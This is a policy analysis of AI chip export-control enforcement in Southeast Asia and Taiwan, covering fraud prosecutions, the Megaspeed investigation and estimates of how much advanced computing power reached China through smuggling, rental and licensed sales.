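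Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. Governments would have to locate AI chips and move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have about 253,000 TPP, roughly one forty-seventh of the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligent AI, so its limits would apply to American as well as Chinese developers.

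The two plans need different members. The strict treaty needs both the United States and China, because either could keep building the prohibited systems if it didn't join. A certification scheme could start with the few countries that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them, since they could withhold supplies from everyone else. The scheme would be easier to set up without China, but host states would then have to decide whether better access to chips was worth the risk of Chinese retaliation.

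## What host governments say and do about private firms

Singapore and Malaysia both say openly that they do not enforce American chip licences, but that they will punish companies that use their territory to evade them. They can do so only when the evasion also breaks a local law, such as a ban on fraud or false customs declarations.

### Why host governments refuse to enforce American rules

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament on 18 February 2025 that any of the world's 200 countries could issue its own export rules, and that Singapore has no legal duty to enforce them all (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Singapore, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, 2025). Singapore enforces the controls that groups of countries have agreed on together, and takes its lead from the UN Security Council.

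A government that enforced every foreign rule would soon have to enforce contradictory ones. The United States wants Malaysian data centres to turn away large Chinese tenants unless BIS approves them, but Chinese law can penalise a company for turning them away. Balakrishnan said he needed to be able to "say the same thing in Beijing and Washington".

Trade hubs also make a practical argument that, in Balakrishnan's words, "the onus is on the company". Singapore's trade is worth three times its annual output, so its officials could not follow every product as it is resold abroad. The company that trades the chips can question its customer directly, and it earns the profit.

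Until November 2026, BIS let ordinary Singaporean companies buy advanced chips without a licence. Singapore can reasonably ask why its customs officers should have been stricter about US export rules than the US government was.

Singapore has reason to act against smugglers to protect its own reputation, whatever it owes the United States. Smugglers use the country partly because suppliers trust a company with a Singapore address, and Balakrishnan acknowledged that some firms might exploit its clean reputation.

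### What three common disclaimers take away from an investigation

When controlled chips go missing, a host government may say that the American rule does not bind it, that the company acted alone, or that the goods never entered its territory. These statements have very different effects on investigators:

| | "The rule does not bind us" | "The company acted alone" | "The goods never came here" |
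|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Police cannot demand them without a suspected local offence | No effect on the company's records | No local warehouse records, but contracts, emails and bank records remain |
| Inspection | American officers need the government's permission and usually the company's consent | No effect | Nothing to inspect |
| Arrest | Police need a local offence | No effect | Possible if someone lied locally |
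| Extradition | Usually impossible unless the conduct is a crime in both countries | No effect | Possible, because the suspects may still be there |
| Seizure | Officers need a local offence | No effect | No servers to seize, but money and property remain |

If a reseller in Johor, Malaysia, lies on a customs form to hide a shipment to Shanghai, the police can investigate that lie and may find the rest of the evidence while doing so.

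When a host government says that a company acted alone, it mostly protects itself from blame under the law of state responsibility. The claim could still discourage investigators from asking what officials knew, including the Malaysian official who received an email about the shipment in the Lui case.

Singapore has relied heavily on the claim that the goods went elsewhere. In early 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was suspected of obtaining barred chips through Singapore. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025) noted that although Singapore accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue, Nvidia had called its shipments there "insignificant".

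Tan See Leng, a trade minister in Singapore, told parliament that deliveries to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. The rest of the sales Nvidia billed there "did not involve physical shipments into Singapore", according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* (2025).

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong described the trade differently in November 2026. CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* quotes him saying that many of the chips are "transshipped through Singapore, or moved directly to other countries". The two accounts are consistent only if Tan excluded goods that pass through Singapore on their way to another country. Singapore's customs officers can reach those goods, if only for a few hours.

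Officers in Singapore need a legal reason to stop a shipment. The Singapore Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* explains that moving strategic goods through the country without the required permit can be an offence. But Singapore's list of strategic goods follows four multilateral agreements, and Tan described the American chip controls as outside such agreements. For most AI servers, a false declaration is therefore a more promising basis for action than a missing permit.

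### Singapore's fraud prosecutions

On 27 February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over server purchases. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said the servers probably contained Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia. He said that a false statement made in Singapore about their final destination would break Singaporean law, according to Singapore Law Watch's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*.

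The case has since grown to four people and four companies. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes an alleged conspiracy by Alan Wei, Jenny Lim and Aaron Woon, who were senior figures in the Aperia group of companies. Between November 2023 and February 2025 they allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The fourth person charged, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that another company would keep its servers and lease them out.

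Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum that individuals face under ECRA. The police have also blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$43 million) and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. They allege that Wei paid for the house partly with about S$38 million from his crimes. Wiki.sg's *Aperia Group Nvidia chips fraud case* records that Wei has pleaded not guilty to all 11 charges and that Aperia denies the allegations.

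Singapore has said that American rules do not bind it, but that has not prevented enforcement in this case. Its prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone needed an American licence, and they can freeze property in Singapore that American officers could not reach without help.

However, a Singaporean provider that told its supplier a Chinese company would rent 2,000 H100s would not have lied to anyone. It might need a licence under the November 2026 rule, but Singapore's prosecutors could not charge it with fraud and would need some other offence.

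Prosecutors also have to prove that a declaration was false. To do that, they may need to find out where the servers ended up, which can require records from several other countries.

### Malaysia's export permits

Malaysia initially had much less law it could apply. After Singapore brought its first charges, Malaysia's trade minister told CNBC that his government did not know where the servers were, according to Portfolio's *Nvidia-botrány* (2025). Two weeks later, his ministry said that nobody had broken the Strategic Trade Act, Malaysia's export control law. The Star's *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case* (2025) reports that the ministry also refused to recognise export restrictions that the UN had not adopted.

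In June 2025 the ministry went further and said that AI servers were not controlled items under the Act (The Star, *Miti on the lookout for legal breaches in AI chip probe*, 2025). An exporter sending a correctly labelled crate of H100s to Shanghai would therefore probably not have broken any Malaysian export control. Here the disclaimer did block enforcement, because Malaysia had neither adopted the American rule nor passed its own.

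On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced in *Export, transshipment and transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin* (2025) that anyone sending these chips out of Malaysia or through it needed a permit, effective immediately. The new Malaysian category mirrors entry 3A090 of the American control list, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. Malaysia can therefore prosecute smugglers under its own law for moving much the same chips that the United States controls.

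The permit rule is narrower than the announcement suggests. It rests on a "catch-all" clause for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list, which applies when the exporter knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse them. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* sets out the procedure:

- The exporter checks whether the chip meets the technical description.
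- If it does, and the shipment may involve a "restricted activity", the exporter sends the government a form at least 30 days before shipping.
- Officials tell the exporter whether it needs a permit, and if so, the exporter applies for one.

A dishonest exporter can decide that nothing about its shipment is suspicious. It may also have a legal argument, because Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act defines restricted activities in terms of weapons of mass destruction, and a Chinese shopping app is not clearly covered. Adding the chips to the main control list would remove this doubt. The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025) reported that the ministry was considering this in July 2025, but a year later Malaysia still described the chips as "unlisted strategic goods" in a notification published as WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

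### Malaysia's missing customer data

Malaysia does not require a permit to import AI chips, and its data centres have not had to tell the government who uses them. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The government would therefore struggle to check that estimate, or to tell BIS which tenants exceed the rental threshold.

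Malaysia's current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November 2026 that a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. He wanted this information because, he said, some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them without using them there (*Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law*).

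Power records could expose a large discrepancy between the number of servers a tenant has imported and the power it uses. A thousand eight-chip servers at full load use roughly 10 megawatts, so investigators should question a tenant that has imported that many and uses only one megawatt. They could not work out the exact number of chips this way, because idle servers use much less power. Serial numbers would help much more, but The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) notes that the minister did not say whether operators would have to report them.

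Johari later limited the plan to chips that fall under American export controls. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) quotes an analyst as saying that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that a company providing only space and power may not know who uses the chips. The article also shows that the ministry still had no details of operators' Chinese customers after the November rule took effect. A Malaysian disclosure law could override the confidentiality agreements, but no firm date for it appears to be public. A separate data centre bill is not due in parliament until 2027.

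### Taiwan, Thailand and the UAE

Taiwan has acted more directly. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung charged a group over alleged illegal exports to China of servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports nine defendants, but the headline of Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives eight.

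Taiwanese prosecutors say 74 servers reached China, 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Some defendants allegedly set up fake websites to make the buyers look real. One defendant, an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang, allegedly authorised the chips' release. Prosecutors want him to serve five years for forgery and breach of trust, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*.

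Taiwanese authorities stopped another 56 servers from leaving. If the figures are complete, they kept 43% of the scheme's servers from reaching China. At the value GZERO Media gives for the other 74, the 56 would be worth about $30 million. That is a large amount for one port's prosecutors, given that American prosecutors have seized a little over $50 million of chips across all their announced cases.

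Taiwan had advantages that a transit country lacks, since the suspects worked there, some of the goods were still there, and Super Micro, by its own account, cooperated with the authorities. But one state's vigilance is not enough, as two-thirds of the servers that got through went via Indonesia.

Thailand and the United Arab Emirates appear to have taken less public action. US officials suspect that OBON, the Thai company in the Super Micro case, helped divert far more hardware than the Taiwanese group, but Thailand does not appear to have announced charges against it. An insider quoted by Portfolio named the UAE as one of three countries on an organised smuggling route to China. The UAE has promised Washington it will protect American technology, but there is little public evidence of how it investigates suspected diversions.

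### China's laws against complying with foreign controls

China rejects the American controls and has laws that can punish companies for following them. The commerce ministry's blocking rules of January 2021 cover foreign measures that wrongly stop Chinese companies from doing ordinary business with companies in other countries. An affected company must report the restriction within 30 days, and the ministry can then order people not to comply with it. If a company complies anyway, a Chinese business harmed as a result can sue it for damages in a Chinese court.

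These rules are well suited to disputes over rented computing power. A Shanghai company that loses the chips it rents in Johor because of the November 2026 rule could report the loss and ask the ministry to act. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, goes further and prohibits any organisation or individual from helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies.

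A Malaysian data centre with no business in China faces little risk from a Chinese court, but a larger cloud company with an office in Shanghai could lose money in one. No ruling against an overseas data centre for turning away a Chinese tenant appears to be public, though the November rule is too recent for this to be much of a guide to future cases.

Chinese law also obstructs investigators. The Data Security Law prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without Chinese government approval, so a cloud tenant in Shanghai would need that approval before handing its training records to an American prosecutor. China does not extradite its own citizens, and it has no extradition treaty with the United States.

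Singapore's refusal to enforce American law leaves room for cooperation. China's laws can make cooperation itself illegal, which is a much more serious obstacle.

### How Megaspeed grew

Three governments have looked into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia. Malaysia began only in November 2026.

Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* traces Megaspeed to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud business with state investors. Company filings show that Megaspeed was called 7Road International until March 2023. CNA's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026) reports that Megaspeed now belongs to Swiftdata, a holding company whose only shareholder is Megaspeed's chief executive, James Tan Yong Pong.

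Megaspeed's ownership matters because the headquarters test covers Chinese-owned companies anywhere. If BIS could prove that a Chinese parent company still controlled Megaspeed, many of the firm's purchases might have been illegal from the start. The public filings do not show such control.

Megaspeed's assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024, and its liabilities rose to nearly $3 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*. Other people's money therefore paid for almost all of its expansion. Investigators would want to know who provided the money and what they got in return, since a customer who pays in advance for a server could be its real buyer.

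Most of the controversy concerns Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which installed its own servers in rented data centre space. It received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology between June 2024 and June 2025, according to trade records cited in The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. Sending the servers to China would have been an illegal reexport, but renting them to Chinese companies from Malaysia might have been lawful, depending on how much of a data centre each customer used and whether BIS interprets its older rules correctly.

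### Two investigations of the same company

The US Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and Singapore's police and customs service began their own in February 2025. The two governments seem to have worked separately at first. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it learned of the American interest in the company only on 24 June 2025, when officers from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to inspect it.

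The inspection was a "post-shipment verification", a visit to check that a buyer has the goods and is using them as declared. Megaspeed agreed to it, and Alice Huang, then its chief executive, attended. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and took her passport to stop her leaving. They took both steps even though Singapore's view is that it need not enforce American controls.

A visit like this is limited because the company can prepare for it. The servers under investigation had also gone through Singapore to Malaysia. The officers could examine documents in Singapore, but to count the machines they would have needed to visit the Malaysian sites or rely on someone who had.

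Singapore's police had to determine whether Megaspeed's declarations were false, and much of the evidence was abroad. They wanted information about Super Micro, which had supplied servers, but the company gave them only limited cooperation. Singapore then asked American officials for help on 7 July 2025 and repeated the request several times from September. In November 2026 the ministry said it had still received little. American prosecutors may have been reluctant to share evidence about Super Micro while preparing the case against its co-founder, whom they charged in March 2026.

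Singapore also seems to have had trouble getting help from Malaysia. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked the Malaysian and American authorities for information about the servers in its wider inquiry. But in November 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his government had received no formal request about Megaspeed from Singapore or the United States. Both statements could be true if the police asked informally or if the earlier request concerned other companies. In either case, the investigation needed Malaysian shipping records, and Malaysia was waiting for a formal request.

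In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Huang over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for misleading them about her role at Megaspeed and returned her passport on 26 February. She left that day, and the police later confirmed that she could not come back. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* cites a Bloomberg report that she is now in China.

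Singapore had kept her in the country for eight months. The United States could have charged her and asked for her extradition during that time, but there is no public sign that it did. Singapore was also investigating six other people, but its police could not arrest them there because none of them had been in the country since the inquiry began.

### Malaysia's checks and Megaspeed's reply

In December 2025 Megaspeed said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal activity. The ministry contradicted this in November 2026. It said that it had never cleared the company and that its visits were part of its routine monitoring of data centres, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*.

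Malaysia was slow to investigate. On 10 November Johari said that his ministry had seen no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law. Two days later he said that if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" (quoted in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)).

He was right about a company that keeps its chips in Malaysia. But if Speedmatrix sent its chips to China after 14 July 2025, the permit rule would probably apply. All the reported shipments arrived before that date, so investigators need to know when any servers left. If they left before the rule began, Malaysia would probably need evidence of another offence, such as a false customs declaration.

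On 13 November the ministry announced that it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country. Later that month Johari referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister. Malaysia has not announced any finding that the company broke the law.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tan says the company has cooperated with BIS and hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and review its compliance. A complete count, including the Malaysian sites, could be useful evidence if the law firm checked serial numbers against Nvidia's sales records and published the results. It would not show who had been renting the chips.

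### The Entity List designation

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing products. BIS applies a presumption of denial to any licence application to supply them, though shipments already in transit have a 30-day grace period, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

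The list includes Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Megaspeed's Thai subsidiary. It also includes Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba-owned Singapore company that had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The arrangement is a reason to ask whether Alibaba helped pay for Speedmatrix's chips or used them, but it does not prove either.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had omitted the footnote that usually extends such a listing to foreign-made products containing American technology. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed advanced AI chips without a licence is illegal wherever they are made. That is plausible, because the November rule kept American jurisdiction over advanced chips worldwide. The omission could matter more for other equipment Megaspeed needs, such as foreign-made networking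 or cooling systems.

The United States did not need Singapore's consent to designate Megaspeed, and Singapore's disclaimers do not explain the delay. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its no-sale list 17 months before the designation, after Commerce officials asked for its sales records. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the Commerce Department's failure to act, and that Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the inquiry.

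Private companies had already become more cautious. Bridge Data Centres told its lenders in February 2026 that it had given another customer 68.4 megawatts of Malaysian capacity once intended for Megaspeed. That is enough to power more than 6,000 eight-chip servers at roughly 10 kilowatts each, not counting cooling. The reports do not say whether Megaspeed gave up the space because it could no longer buy chips, but a cloud company that cannot get new hardware would have little need for more data centre space.

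### Whether American pressure changed conduct

Host governments have often acted soon after Washington did:

| American action | What the host government did next |
|---|---|
| Investigation of DeepSeek's chips, January 2025 | Singapore charged three men with fraud on 27 February |
| Pressure on Malaysia to stop chips reaching China, 2025 | Malaysia introduced export permits on 14 July |
| New licence requirements, announced on 16 November 2026 | Singapore offered to help with American inspections on 17 November |
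| Megaspeed's designation, 23 November 2026 | Singapore said on 24 November that it was working on an enforcement mechanism with Washington |

The timing suggests American influence most strongly in the case of Malaysia's permits. Within four months, the government went from refusing to recognise unilateral export restrictions to copying the American chip categories into its own rules. Reuters linked the change to American pressure, and Malaysia's ministry said it wanted to close gaps in its regulations.

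The evidence is weaker for Singapore's prosecutions. Shanmugam said the police had not acted at any foreign country's request, and Singapore's government has good reasons to prosecute fraud because it depends on its reputation among traders. The American investigation may have drawn attention to the servers without determining how Singapore responded.

Singapore's offer of inspections was a smaller change than it appeared, since BIS had already visited Megaspeed in 2025. Wong also said that the government knows "exactly" how data centres in Singapore use their chips, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. If so, American inspections there could be quick and thorough, but they would not cover the much larger number of chips that go elsewhere.

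A week later Wong went further, saying that Singapore wanted to find "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He gave no details. Regular inspections and faster sharing of shipping records would fit his description, and both would have helped in the Megaspeed case. Singapore seems much less likely to let American officers search buildings or arrest people.

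Malaysia's most recent changes cannot all be responses to the November rule, because it began checking Speedmatrix's exports three days before BIS announced the rule. Newspapers were already covering the Nvidia scandal heavily, and the ministry may have expected new restrictions or been embarrassed by its earlier inaction. *Govt Urges Transparency From NVIDIA Regarding Its Corporate Partners* reports that, after the designation, Johari told Malaysian data centres to avoid the listed companies. Malaysia still does not enforce American law, but its minister was in effect helping BIS to isolate two Malaysian companies.

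Pressure on host governments works best while they have no good substitute for American chips. Mint's *South-East Asia makes an AI power grab* reports that Wong, on his first visit to China as prime minister, warned that the more restrictions a country imposes on others, the more they will look for "alternative solutions and sources". If Chinese chips become good enough for Malaysian data centres, Washington will have less to offer in return for inspections and customer records.

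## How much computing power reaches barred users despite the licences

The best current estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, though the true figure could be less than half or more than twice that. Chinese companies probably had access to even more computing power in foreign data centres, which they could mostly rent lawfully until November 2026. Licensed sales of advanced chips have been far smaller than the number of approvals suggests.

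Prosecuting a few middlemen may be enough if little computing power is smuggled into China, but the case for making sellers, cloud providers and host governments do more is much stronger if smuggling supplies a third of the computing power inside the country.

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e), found by dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. An H200 counts as one and a B200 as about 2.3. The measure ignores memory, so it undervalues some chips. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may be better than an H100 for running trained models.

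### The first estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed in October 2023 that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or plausibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. It gave a 50% chance that more than 12,500 would arrive in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort.

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, raised their earlier estimate of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 more than tenfold, to about 140,000. Their range is 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their model multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each one sells in a year. Both inputs come from press investigations and are very uncertain, so they ran a simulation that tries many combinations of the two.

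They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with restricted chips and 75 for single cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

Some of these listings may be fake, and two sellers can advertise the same stock. But the largest buyers probably negotiate directly with suppliers instead of using a public marketplace. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

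### Epoch AI's two calculations

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, produced the most detailed public estimate of how much computing power reaches barred users in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It calculated the amount twice, once from chips that went missing outside China and once from the market inside China.

The first calculation starts with allegations from court records and journalism, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000) account for 89% of that. Prosecutors have proved neither amount. The Megaspeed figure is based on the difference between two numbers reported by Bloomberg, the at least 136,000 chips that the company had imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia had catalogued. The other 50,000 could be in China, but they could also be in storage or in a building that nobody visited.

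Epoch discounts the allegations for such doubts and then scales them up for smuggling that nobody has detected. A simplified version of the calculation, using the middle of each range, looks like this:

- Super Micro, three-quarters of 141,000: about 106,000
- Megaspeed, half of 111,000: about 55,000
- All other cases: about 30,000
- Total, less 20% for inaccurate reports: about 153,000
- Divided by a detection rate of 25%: about 610,000

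Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The detection rate, which is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found, matters most and has the least evidence behind it, since Epoch based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The simplified total rises to 1.5 million if the rate is only 10% and falls to about 190,000 if it is 80%.

The second calculation follows the vendor method that Grunewald and Fist used. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so vendors advertise openly and some talk to reporters. Epoch assumed there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, most selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It raised the upper limit for part of 2025 because a Financial Times investigation reported $1 billion in sales over three months (summarised in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*). It also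 added an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000.

Estimates based on interviews with vendors can be too high or too low. A broker may exaggerate his stock to impress customers, and reporters look for the biggest deals, but a company that smuggles chips for its own use has no reason to talk to anyone.

Epoch then averaged the two simulations to get 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range, which is justified only if the simulations' errors are independent. Both simulations draw on some of the same press reports, and five sellers appear in both sets of evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

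| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 194,000 to 1.3 million H100e |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e |
| SemiAnalysis | Unclear | 2.1 to 3.4 million H100e | None published |

The first three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch used their vendor model. One new case can also change the results a lot. The Super Micro charges raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

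SemiAnalysis's estimate of 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled hardware is well above Epoch's range when converted to H100 equivalents. Chips that arrived in 2026 may account for some of the difference. SemiAnalysis has not published its method, so its figure deserves less weight than Epoch's.

### Customs records and building plans

Customs data provide a check independent of brokers and prosecutors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis of server exports from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of these imports in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price of $35,000 a chip implied by the Lui case, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 91,000 chips.

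Smuggling is a plausible explanation, because an exporter in Malaysia has more reason to hide a shipment than an importer in China has. But customs services can record the same goods differently. Malaysia may not count goods that only pass through its ports as exports, even if China records them as coming from Malaysia. Also, not every server contains restricted chips. The comparison also misses chips that travel by other routes or cross the Chinese border under a false label, such as the "tea" or "toys" that some of the sellers described by Grunewald and Fist put on their shipments.

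The research organisation C4ADS (2026) analysed Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data, counting only chips that the documents explicitly mention. It found 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in about six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. This is much firmer evidence than a simulation, but it gives only a minimum, which C4ADS says is almost certainly below the true total.

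Building plans can overstate how much computing power reaches barred users. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that companies planned to install about 115,000 restricted Nvidia processors in data centres in western China. The plans show demand and suggest that the companies expected to find a supplier, but they do not show that any chips arrived.

A sudden rise in imports to a transit country is also ambiguous. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. If these were all eight-chip servers at the Lui price, there would be about 6,700 of them, drawing roughly 67 megawatts. Malaysia had about 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity by late 2026, which is enough for that month's imports, but it would have had to build more to absorb two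 years of imports at that rate.

### Why Singapore's invoices prove little

Grunewald and Fist also cite Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024 as a sign of diversion. The Singaporean government puts the share at about 22%. Both figures count sales billed to Singapore, but goods delivered there made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue.

About $21 of every $22 billed to Singapore was for hardware that went elsewhere. A multinational might pay for servers through its Singapore office and install them in Ohio, or a smuggler might use a Singapore company to order servers for Shanghai. The two sales look the same in Nvidia's breakdown of revenue by billing address.

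Many of Southeast Asia's data centres serve companies abroad, so the number of local start-ups is a poor measure of how many chips the region needs. Grunewald and Fist use that number to argue that the region could not have needed so many chips. They point out that founders started only 300 AI companies there between 2013 and 2024, compared with 394 in Germany. Also, most of the hardware billed to Singapore may not have gone to Southeast Asia.

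The 1% figure also does not rule out Singapore's involvement. In the Aperia case, prosecutors allege that people in Singapore lied to suppliers about servers that probably ended up in Malaysia. A scheme like that could greatly increase Singapore's billings while adding almost nothing to its deliveries. To measure diversion, investigators need the delivery address of each order and evidence that the servers are still there.

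### Renting chips abroad before November 2026

ChinaTalk estimated the size of every route by which Chinese companies get computing power:

| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
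| Chips used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Remote use is the largest source, at more than twice the estimate for smuggling. It includes a large cluster in Johor that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses through the American company Oracle, and projects by Tencent and Alibaba elsewhere in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk based its estimate on deals it found in tender documents and press reports, then multiplied the result to allow for deals it had missed. It asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their capacity served Chinese companies, and none would say.

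The market is large enough for ChinaTalk's total to be possible. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent commercially. Chinese companies would need about 11% of that rentable compute to reach ChinaTalk's total, or less if some of their capacity is in clusters built only for them.

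The delay in sending data over long distances seems unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using this capacity for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts they can for that reason. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so it matters little whether the engineer is in Johor or Beijing. The delay is a serious problem only if a company splits one run between distant sites. China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, as one reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed out.

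Most of these rentals cannot be counted as violations, though BIS now disputes this for tenants that used more than half of a data centre. They show how much computing power barred users could still get despite the controls on shipments. The November 2026 rule may lead some of these users to buy smuggled chips instead. Epoch suggests that something similar happened in 2025, when US restrictions on H20 sales to China gave companies there a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips.

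### Licensed sales: 879,000 approvals and few deliveries

The US Commerce Department also approved the sale of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed on 19 November 2026 (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). The licences covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have added more computing power than Epoch thinks smugglers had supplied in two years.

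Very few of the approved chips had arrived by the summer. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had delivered no H200s by May, although about ten companies had been cleared to buy them. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small. This is consistent with the committee's figure, which counts approvals rather than deliveries.

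Deliveries then seem to have risen for a time. Nvidia's Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October would equal roughly 69,000 chips at the Lui price, or 8% of the number approved. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, but the sales may include other products. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

Deliveries normally fall short of approvals. When an earlier committee chair released figures on licences for blacklisted Chinese companies, BIS replied that licences generally last four years and that exporters leave many partly unused (The Straits Times' *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2023)). China can also stop a sale that the United States has approved, as it did by restricting imports of the H20 after the United States allowed sales to resume in July 2025.

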